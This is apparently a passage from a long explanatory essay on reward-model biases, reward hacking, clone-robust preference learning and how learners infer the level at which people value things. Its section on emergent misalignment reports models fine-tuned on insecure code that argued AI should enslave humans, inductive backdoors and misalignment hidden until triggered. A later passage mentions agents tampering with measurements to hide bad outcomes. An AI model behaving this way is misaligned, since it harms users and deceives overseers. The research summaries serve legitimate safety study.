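The figures are percentages of correct choices, and the models in the columns with the phrase were also trained on data containing it. A reward model that always chose the answer with the phrase when only one had it, and was otherwise as accurate as before, would score about 62 percent on similar data. The ordinary model scored slightly lower, so the phrase seems to have overridden most of what it had learned about quality.

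CausalRM, proposed by Yang and colleagues, splits the network's internal description of an answer into two parts. The reward depends only on the first, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A second predictor learns to predict people's choices from the other part, while the network is trained to make that predictor fail. The two parts together must also be enough to reconstruct the original description, so that the network can't simply discard information.

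The method works well in this test, but the reason is unclear. The phrase does predict people's choices in the training data, so by the method's own logic it belongs in the first part. The limit on information may leave no room for it. If so, success depends on the planted attribute being less useful than the real ones, and the method might fail to exclude an attribute that accompanies quality more closely. CausalRM also gave nearly the same average reward to maths answers of every length. The other reward models penalized long maths answers, although reward models for chatbots are usually criticized for favouring length, so "favours long answers" is too general a description of what reward models learn.

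### Training a model to ignore an attribute

Most remedies require someone to specify which attribute the reward model should ignore, though CausalRM does not. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the attribute, added it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on the modified pairs. Disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for list formatting and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. The reward models had favored lists and flattery no more than people did, and the modified pairs trained them to score answers with those attributes lower.

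Moya and colleagues instead add ties, which are pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in the unwanted attribute. Each answer counts as the winner half the time. If $m$ is the difference between the two scores, the average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(m) + \log \sigma(-m)\right]$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when $m = 0$. If the model gives a padded answer a lead of 2 over an equally good short one, the loss is 1.13, and training reduces the lead. Once the lead is zero, the tie has no further effect, so the model stops favoring padding but doesn't learn to penalize it. For the same reason, adding ties between answers the model already scores equally is a waste of effort. Moya and colleagues found that choosing ties with large leads, or those with the largest estimated effect, reduced the model's reliance on the attribute about as much as a larger random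 selection did.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs that differ in an attribute people do value, such as an answer and a less accurate version of it. A reward model needs both kinds of pair, because a model that ignored every attribute would pass any test of whether it ignores the irrelevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests models on two longer versions of an answer, one that stays on topic and one that drifts off it. For models trained with its method, the extra length did not affect the score, but the drift did.

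Engineers can also intervene inside a trained reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features people can often interpret. Suppressing the features for text formatting made one reward model less biased, and suppressing the same features in five others improved their accuracy on hard cases by up to 28 percent. The same features work in several models, which suggests that part of what a reward model generalizes comes from the underlying language model and not from the comparisons. However, accuracy on easy cases fell, probably because formatting also helps these models judge whether an answer is clear.

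### A penalty that moves the problem

Removing one attribute can increase the influence of another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

Raising the penalty $\lambda$ from 0 to 8 shortened answers from an average of 204 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 170, as intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. The same training without the penalty left both unchanged. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change with or without the penalty.

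Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as the chatbot exploiting confidence once length was no longer rewarded. Part of the explanation may be simpler. Phrases such as "probably" and "I'm not certain" make an answer longer, so a penalty on length also penalizes hedging. In either case, a designer who checked only answer length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

They also reviewed 30 published remedies. Five lowered the true quality of answers in at least one setting. Twelve improved the trained chatbot's answers, but the researchers who proposed them had not checked whether other unwanted attributes had grown. For the other 13, the researchers had not measured the quality of a trained chatbot's answers. According to a theorem in the paper, no score calculated on a fixed test set can show whether a remedy works, even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known. The same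 corrected reward model can succeed with one chatbot and fail with another, because the two start with different answers and training changes them in different ways. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend training at least two chatbots against the corrected reward and measuring several attributes of their answers.

### Near-duplicate answers

What a reward model learns also depends on which answers people compared. This resembles the red-bus/blue-bus problem, except that the duplicates are in the training data. Suppose people compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. Sixty percent rank romance first, then art, then food; 25 percent rank art first, then romance, then food; and 15 percent rank art first, then food, then romance.

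| Description | Average win rate, three descriptions | Average win rate, food description duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| Art | 70.0% | 80.0% |

People choose romance over art 60 percent of the time and over food 85 percent of the time, and they always choose art over food. Including a second, nearly identical description of food adds another option that art always beats, so art overtakes romance in average win rate even though nobody's preferences have changed.

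When every pair of options is compared equally often, the usual training, with a small penalty on large scores, ranks options by their average win rate. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that this training is not robust to approximate clones. With a robust method, adding an option close enough to an existing one would change the learned scores as little as we like.

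Their remedy gives each option $x$ a weight $w(x)$, which is the share of all possible options that lie closer to $x$ than to any other option in the data. The training then minimizes

$$-\sum_{x,\,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

where $p(x \succ y)$ is how often people choose $x$ over $y$, $r$ is the learned score, and $\lambda$ now sets the size of the penalty on large scores. If the three descriptions of Paris each had a weight of one third, the two versions of the food description would share a third between them. Art's extra win would then count for nothing, and romance would stay ahead.

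Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust if each person's liking for an option changes only gradually as its attributes change. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, with the same model playing three types of reader. Adding near-duplicates changed the top-scoring topic from romance to art under ordinary training, but barely changed the weighted version's scores. They built this example to show the problem and note that it doesn't measure how common near-duplicates are in real data. The proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair, whereas people usually see each chatbot answer only once.

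The weights depend on a measure of distance between texts, which in the experiment came from a language model's numerical summary of each text. If the summary placed all descriptions of food close together, the method would treat a restaurant guide and a history of bread as near-duplicates. Choosing the distance measure therefore means choosing how broad a category can be while its members still count as the same thing.

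### Narrow training with broad effects

Length, flattery and stock phrases are shallow attributes, but language models sometimes generalize to something much more abstract than their training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; published in *Nature* in January 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the assistant did not mention. When asked about unrelated matters, the model sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. It did so in about 20 percent of its answers to selected questions. The model learned by imitating examples rather than from rewards, but the ambiguity is the same, since the narrower rule "write insecure code" would also have fitted every example.

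In a control, the user asked for similar insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. So the misbehaviour depended on the apparent purpose of the person or assistant behind the code, not on the code alone.

In a later paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues found the same kind of jump without any harmful examples. They trained a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to act as if it were in the nineteenth century, for instance citing the telegraph as a recent invention. Another model, trained on 90 harmless facts that together fit Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner, took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

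The most natural explanation is that the model infers a hidden state, such as who is speaking or when, and then answers accordingly. The bird names fit this well. But several other explanations of the insecure-code result are still possible:

- The training may have weakened the model's earlier safety training. This fits poorly with the security-class control, and the insecure-code models also behaved differently from models trained to comply with harmful requests.
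- "Be harmful" may simply be easier for a network to learn than "be harmful in code", in which case no inference about a speaker is needed.
- Flawed code and malicious talk may occur together in the text the model first learned from, so that strengthening one strengthens the other.

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it has inferred a character or learned an association between kinds of text. The effect was also inconsistent, since most answers to the same questions were normal. *Conditional Misalignment*, a 2026 follow-up by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, reports that common remedies can merely hide the misbehaviour until some feature of the context triggers it.

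Language models don't always generalize at the abstract level either. In the benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues, models were given examples in which a value and a surface feature always occurred together, and they usually followed the surface feature when the two were separated. Those models were given the choices in a prompt, whereas Betley and colleagues changed the model itself, and nobody has run the two tests on matched examples. We can't yet predict the level of abstraction just from knowing that the learner is a language model.

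### Whether any of them values a particular

None of these experiments shows a system that values one individual object apart from its copies, and most could not have. In Brown and Young's mazes, every episode contained a new red cross, so an agent that cared about one particular cross would have earned nothing once it was gone. Three-year-olds can keep track of an object when someone swaps it with an identical one in front of them. The agents could not have done this, because they had no memory from one image to the next.

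A reward model that reads only a question and an answer cannot distinguish the answer from an exact copy, just as a model that sees only photographs cannot distinguish Ana's mug from an identical one. If it memorizes an answer from its training and scores it unusually highly, it will score every copy of that answer just as highly. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues assumes, as Lancaster's theory does, that people are indifferent between an option and a perfect copy of it.

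Training could make a language model favour a named person or thing, such as "the mug from Ana's father", but the model might simply prefer whatever fits that description. To test whether it keeps track of the mug itself, we could tell it that someone has secretly swapped the mug for a copy and moved the label across. A model that valued that particular mug would look for the original. However, a model might also say it would do this merely because people in its training data would, so the test would need to give it a real choice between the two mugs and a history from which to work out which is which.

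## How a learner can find the level and act before it knows

The simplest way for an assistant to find out why Ana picks her green mug is to ask her. Reward models usually lack this information because their training data record only which option people chose. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) collect people's reasons along with their choices.

### Asking for the reason

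Their method can ask which of two options is better in each respect, such as colour or material, as well as which is better overall. The reward model scores each attribute separately and combines the scores, and training minimizes

$$L = (1-\eta)\,L_{\text{options}} + \eta\,L_{\text{attributes}}$$

Here $L_{\text{options}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on whole options, $L_{\text{attributes}}$ applies the same formula to one attribute's score at a time, and $\eta$ sets the balance between them. An $\eta$ of 0.5 worked best.

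The method can also ask people to describe what mattered in their choice. It assumes that any attribute they leave out was irrelevant to that choice, since a helpful speaker would have mentioned it. Linguists call this pragmatic inference. The method then creates new comparisons by swapping the unmentioned attributes between the two options and keeping the same winner.

Ana's morning choices between the green ceramic mug and the white glass one determine only that her weights on green and ceramic add up to 2. Suppose she says each time that she chose by the material. The learner then swaps the colours and records that a white ceramic mug would beat a green glass one just as often, so her weight on ceramic minus her weight on green is also 2. Together, the two equations give a weight of 2 on ceramic and 0 on green.

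The second equation comes from what Ana didn't say, so it can be wrong. If her real weights are 1.5 for ceramic and 0.5 for green, and she mentions only ceramic, the learner will predict that she chooses a white ceramic mug over a green glass one 88 percent of the time, when the true figure is 73 percent.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on imaginary mushrooms with six attributes, such as colour, smell and weight, each with three possible values. In their simulations, one, three or all six attributes affected how good a mushroom was. When two mushrooms differ in every attribute, a single answer yields up to 31 additional comparisons if one attribute matters, up to seven if three matter, and none if all six do. As this suggests, the full method needed fewer examples to learn an accurate reward than learning from ordinary comparisons did, and its advantage was greatest when few attributes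 mattered. Attribute questions and verbal reasons each helped on their own.

They then asked 36 people 30 questions each, with 12 people for each way of asking. The answers produced the same ranking of methods. Participants who only compared attributes one by one found the task harder and slower than those who only picked mushrooms. Participants who picked mushrooms and also described what mattered did not find it harder or slower, though with 12 people per group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

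A more serious limitation is that the researchers gave participants a scoring rule for mushrooms and trained them to use it, so the participants were not expressing their own tastes. The study therefore shows that people can report reasons they have just learned, but not that they know why they like their own mugs. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments gave conflicting answers about simple bets, so people's accounts of their reasons may also depend on how someone asks for them.

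Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences don't break down into attributes. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring separately about size, colour or bounce. Attachment to a particular object is an even harder case, because a learner that recorded Ana's reason as "gift from her father" would predict that any other gift from him would be just as good.

### Asking about what the learner missed

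Later researchers have tried to make each question more useful. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot names an attribute that a person's demonstrations covered poorly and asks for new demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) object that this requires more demonstrations from someone who has already struggled to give them. Their robot instead shows the person two movements and asks which is better.

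The robot starts by sorting attributes into three groups. It keeps what it learned about attributes that the demonstrations covered well. For those they covered badly, it discards its estimates and treats every weight as equally plausible. It uses a language model to identify attributes that seem irrelevant, and holds their weights near zero. Without this sorting, a robot whose owner paid little attention to how close the coffee came to people might start out fairly sure that this distance doesn't matter, and waste its first questions correcting the mistake.

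The robot also tells the person which attributes it is unsure about and asks them to focus on those. In simulations with a robot arm, the corrected starting point improved on standard methods by up to 30.8 percent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the corrected starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other.

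A person directed to look at only one attribute, however, never trades it off against the others, so the robot can infer its relative importance only from how consistent the person's answers are. Relying on a language model to list the irrelevant attributes is also risky, because it might reasonably judge that who gave someone a mug has nothing to do with making coffee. The robot would then need a lot of evidence to learn otherwise.

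All these methods need a list of attributes to ask about. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) instead learns the attributes from what users do while exploring a robot's behaviour. For chatbots, another difficulty is changing one attribute of an answer without changing the rest, which Peng and colleagues expected to be hard for attributes like toxicity. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model rewrite an answer to remove one attribute, and lets the model return nothing if it can't find a suitable edit.

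### Which mug to offer

If Ana doesn't know why she likes her mug, or is tired of explaining, the assistant can offer her something else for her morning coffee and see whether she takes it. A good offer is one she would accept under some of the remaining readings of her choice and refuse under others. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes a family of learning algorithms that query only cases where the remaining hypotheses differ in this way.

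Suppose the assistant considers three readings equally likely: Ana values this particular mug, mugs of that model, or coffee that stays hot. It can offer an exact copy, a white ceramic mug or a steel thermos in place of her mug. As before, her mug is worth 2 more than an option that lacks what she values. If she values hot coffee, the white ceramic mug is as good as her own, and we assume the thermos is worth 2 more than either.

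Merker and colleagues choose the question with the highest mutual information, which is the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty. If $P(r)$ is the probability of reading $r$, and $p_r$ is the probability that Ana accepts the offer under that reading, the information is

$$I = H\Big(\sum_r P(r)\,p_r\Big) - \sum_r P(r)\,H(p_r)$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. A good question has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the learner knew the right reading. The middle columns give the percentage of mornings on which Ana would accept each offer.

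| Offer | This very mug | Mugs of that model | Hot coffee | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 12 | 50 | 50 | 0.11 |
| White ceramic mug | 12 | 12 | 50 | 0.12 |
| Steel thermos | 12 | 12 | 88 | 0.43 |

The thermos is the best offer by a wide margin, even though it can't separate the first two readings. The copy and the white mug do badly because under some readings Ana is indifferent and would choose at random.

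If Ana refuses the thermos, the probability that she mainly wants hot coffee falls from 33 to 6 percent, and the probability of each of the other two readings rises to 47 percent. The copy then becomes the most informative offer, narrowly ahead of offering the thermos again. A learner should therefore recalculate which offer is most informative after each answer instead of working through a fixed list.

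Letting Ana say that she doesn't mind would also help. If she could do this and never made mistakes, each offer would provide 0.92 bits of information, and the copy and either of the other two offers would together identify the right reading.

The calculation considers only the readings on the list. If Ana likes the mug for its handle, she will accept the copy half the time and refuse the thermos, and the assistant will conclude that she values mugs of that model. That conclusion is accurate enough for buying a replacement, but it will mislead the assistant about a different mug with the same handle.

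### Borrowing people's sense of similarity

A learner can also start with human judgments about which things are alike. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, describe a robot that someone scolds for stealing candy. The robot should then avoid similar wrongs without trying each one, so it needs to judge similarity much as the person does.

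In the kind of model they use, the similarities control how far a value spreads. If the learner knows only that one object is worth $y$, and has no noise to allow for, its estimate for a new object is

$$\hat y_{\text{new}} = \frac{k(\text{new}, \text{old})}{k(\text{old}, \text{old})}\; y$$

where $k$ measures how similar two things are. With a ratio of 0.8 between Ana's mug and another ceramic one, the learner gives the new mug 1.6 of the 2 units. A learner with partly free constants gives the same estimate when the constants have a prior variance $t^2$ of 0.25. A table of similarities can therefore set the level of abstraction, and people's judgments could supply one where choices can't.

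Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people to rate how moral each one was and how similar the actions were to one another. They then took similarity tables for the same actions from 16 text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and from several GPT models. They gave each table to a simple learning agent, which could not change it. On each of 1,000 turns, the agent chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25 and received a reward based on people's ratings. In a second phase, it chose among the other 25 actions without further learning.

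Agents generalized better when their similarities between actions were closer to people's. For morality, the correlation between this closeness and average reward was 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on the new actions. The researchers repeated the experiment with nine other qualities, including honesty, fairness and loyalty. On new actions, the correlation was positive for every quality except difficulty, which may depend too much on the person doing the action. The similarities between old and new actions mattered most, as the researchers had predicted mathematically.

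The evidence that human-like similarities make learning safer is weaker. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, agents with more human-like similarities took slightly more bad actions while learning, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.22. They took fewer bad actions for the other six qualities.

A control experiment shows that no similarity table suits every task. When the reward was the length of an action's description, a learner using a table based on length scored an average of 80, compared with 70 using the human table. When the reward was for morality, the learner scored 80 and took 38 bad actions with the human table, compared with a score of 44 and 594 bad actions with the length table.

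Wynn and colleagues also tested nine chatbots that chose actions by reading the descriptions and past rewards. As expected, more human-like similarity judgments were associated with higher reward and fewer immoral actions, but the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.16. Most of the chatbots averaged less than one immoral action, which left little room for improvement, so they suggest using a harder task.

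Human similarity judgments may not help with attachment. Most people would say that Ana's mug and an exact copy are as similar as two things can be, so a learner using that judgment would value both equally. The ratings in these experiments were also averages over many people, whereas the father's gift is special only to Ana and her family.

### Replacing the mug

An assistant often has to act before it has settled the question. Suppose Ana's green mug has a chip, and the assistant can throw it out and buy an identical one. It gives a probability of 0.7 to the reading that she values the mug's attributes and 0.3 to the reading that she values this mug. Replacing it gains 1 unit of utility if she values the attributes and loses 10 if she values the mug itself. The expected value is

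$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 10 = -2.3$$

so the assistant should leave the mug alone, which is worth 0, even though the more likely reading favours replacing it. Asking first is better still. If a question costs Ana 0.1 in bother and she answers correctly, the assistant replaces the mug only when she wants it to:

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 - 0.1 = 0.6$$

With these numbers, asking is the best policy when the probability that she values only the attributes is between 10 and 99 percent. Below that range the assistant should leave the mug alone, and above it the assistant should replace the mug without asking. A learner that acted on its most probable reading would replace the mug whenever that probability was above 50 percent.

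Asking Ana is worthwhile only if her answer is fairly reliable. If it is right with probability $q$ under either reading, asking and then following her answer is worth $0.7q - 3(1-q) - 0.1$, which is positive only if $q$ is above 84 percent. Her choices are weaker evidence than a considered answer. If the assistant offers her a copy one morning and she takes it, the probability that she values only the attributes rises from 70 to 90.7 percent, just short of the 90.9 percent at which replacing the mug breaks even. If she takes the copy on a second morning, the probability rises to 97.6 percent.

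The assistant can't get the figure of 10 from the log of her mornings. Her choices show how much she prefers the green mug for one cup of coffee, but not how she would feel if it were gone. The assistant would need general knowledge about what gifts from parents mean to people, or would have to ask her about that too.

Losing a particular object that someone values is so harmful because nothing can replace it. If the assistant throws out an ordinary ceramic mug by mistake, it can buy another with the same attributes for a few dollars and some annoyance. But if Ana valued the particular mug her father gave her, no purchase will restore it. The mistake also destroys evidence, because the assistant can no longer offer her a choice between the original and a copy. Other losses can be permanent too, such as when a maker has discontinued the only glaze she likes, but the loss of a valued particular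 is always permanent once the object is destroyed.

The assistant can often avoid the problem by making its action reversible. Suppose it buys the new mug and puts the old one in a cupboard. If Ana wanted the old one, she can take it out again, and the loss is perhaps 0.5 instead of 10. The expected value is then $0.7 - 0.15 = 0.55$, almost as good as asking. But this works only if she notices the change while the assistant still has the old mug.

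Too much caution also has a price. Suppose a house contains 300 worn-out things like sponges and light bulbs, and for each one there is a 99.5 percent chance that nobody is attached to it. With the same gains and losses as before, the totals are:

| Policy | Expected value for 300 things |
|---|---|
| Replace everything without asking | 283.5 |
| Ask about each thing first | 268.5 |
| Replace nothing | 0 |

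Replacing everything is still the best of these policies, although it will destroy 1.5 valued objects on average. Treating every choice as an attachment to a particular object would forgo almost 300 units of benefit, equivalent to losing about 30 treasured mugs. It can also be dangerous, for example if the assistant leaves a dead smoke alarm on the ceiling in case someone is fond of it. Constant questions may make the answers less reliable, because someone who has answered 200 of them may stop reading carefully, and their accuracy may fall below the required 84 percent.

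A sensible assistant would replace the sponge without asking, but would ask about the mug, gifts, photographs and anything with a name written on it.

### Keeping several extrapolations

These calculations assume that someone has already listed the readings. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, has proposed that a system generate them itself when its situation changes. *Concept extrapolation key posts* defines concept extrapolation as safely extending a concept or goal from a narrow training situation to a more general one. Concept extrapolation addresses a problem Armstrong calls model splintering, in which the concepts behind a goal stop working as they did in training.

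In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong describes images that show either two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but a program could sort the images by any curve of any digit. New unlabeled images show which distinctions matter. If some have a zero above a one, the system needs to distinguish the upper digit from the lower. If they instead join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, it needs a different distinction.

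Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, turn this idea into a training method. With two classifiers, it works as follows:

1. Both learn to give the correct answer on the labelled examples.
2. The program finds the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most.
3. It trains them to disagree more confidently on those examples and leaves the rest alone.
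4. A person then uses a few new labels to pick the right classifier, or the system keeps both as a measure of its uncertainty.

For Ana's mugs, the labelled examples would be green ceramic mugs she took and white glass ones she refused. Given unlabelled pictures of white ceramic and green glass mugs, one classifier might learn to sort by colour and the other by material. The learner can also use their disagreements to choose which mugs to ask Ana about.

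Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied an earlier version to CoinRun, the game in which agents learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin. Their agent explored 50 levels without rewards, with the coin in random places. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. In one variant, a person chose the correct goal from two pictures. In a "prudent" variant, the agent pursued the average of the two rewards.

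| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

Unlike the ordinary agent, the agents that used candidate rewards also practised on levels with the coin in new places, so some of their lead may come from that practice. The best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. But a single human choice between two pictures helped, and the prudent agent improved without any human choices.

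When designers know what might change, a simpler remedy is to vary it in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that agents made this mistake less often when the coin's position varied more in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Concept extrapolation is more useful when nobody can produce labelled examples that separate the goals.

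Daniels and colleagues also tested their method on photographs of birds, in which waterbirds usually appear against water and land birds against land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, it was 71 percent accurate, compared with 51 percent for ordinary training and 68 percent for a similar method that Lee and colleagues had proposed in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Another experiment used cases in which an AI agent may tamper with measurements to hide a bad outcome, much as the assistant in an earlier example paid nursing-home staff to make Omar's mother smile. Daniels and colleagues' method detected false measurements better than most alternatives, but not as well as a technique designed for the task.

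The results depend heavily on the settings. The designer must assume a minimum share of new cases on which the two concepts disagree. The 71 percent figure for birds came from assuming half, and assuming a tenth gave only 54 percent. Classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, such as the picture's brightness. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that, in methods of this kind, using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that generating more hypotheses did not solve the problem.

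A system that has the right candidates must still decide how to act on them. Armstrong suggests combining them conservatively, for instance by adding the logarithms of their values, so an option that is terrible under one reading scores badly overall. Suppose throwing out Ana's mug and buying a copy scores 10 if she values the attributes and 0.1 if she values the mug, while buying a copy and keeping the original scores 10 and 9. The natural logarithms add up to 0 for the first plan and 4.5 for the second.

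Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objects that two extrapolations can be exact opposites. Past evidence that someone wants a high bank balance is also consistent with their wanting a low one after some future date, and no plan is good under both readings. Armstrong replies that a system should ignore a reversal unless the person's behaviour gives some evidence of it, and he calls conservative combination "more a placeholder than a full method". The prudent agent in CoinRun avoided the conflict because it could get the coin and then continue to the right. Ana's assistant can also satisfy both readings if it has a cupboard, but not if the mug is broken and it must choose between repairing it and throwing it away.

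Disagreement between candidates is also a useful warning only if one of them is right. Classifiers that take only photographs as input will all give Ana's mug and a perfect copy the same score, so the assistant will have no reason to ask and may confidently throw out the mug her father gave her.
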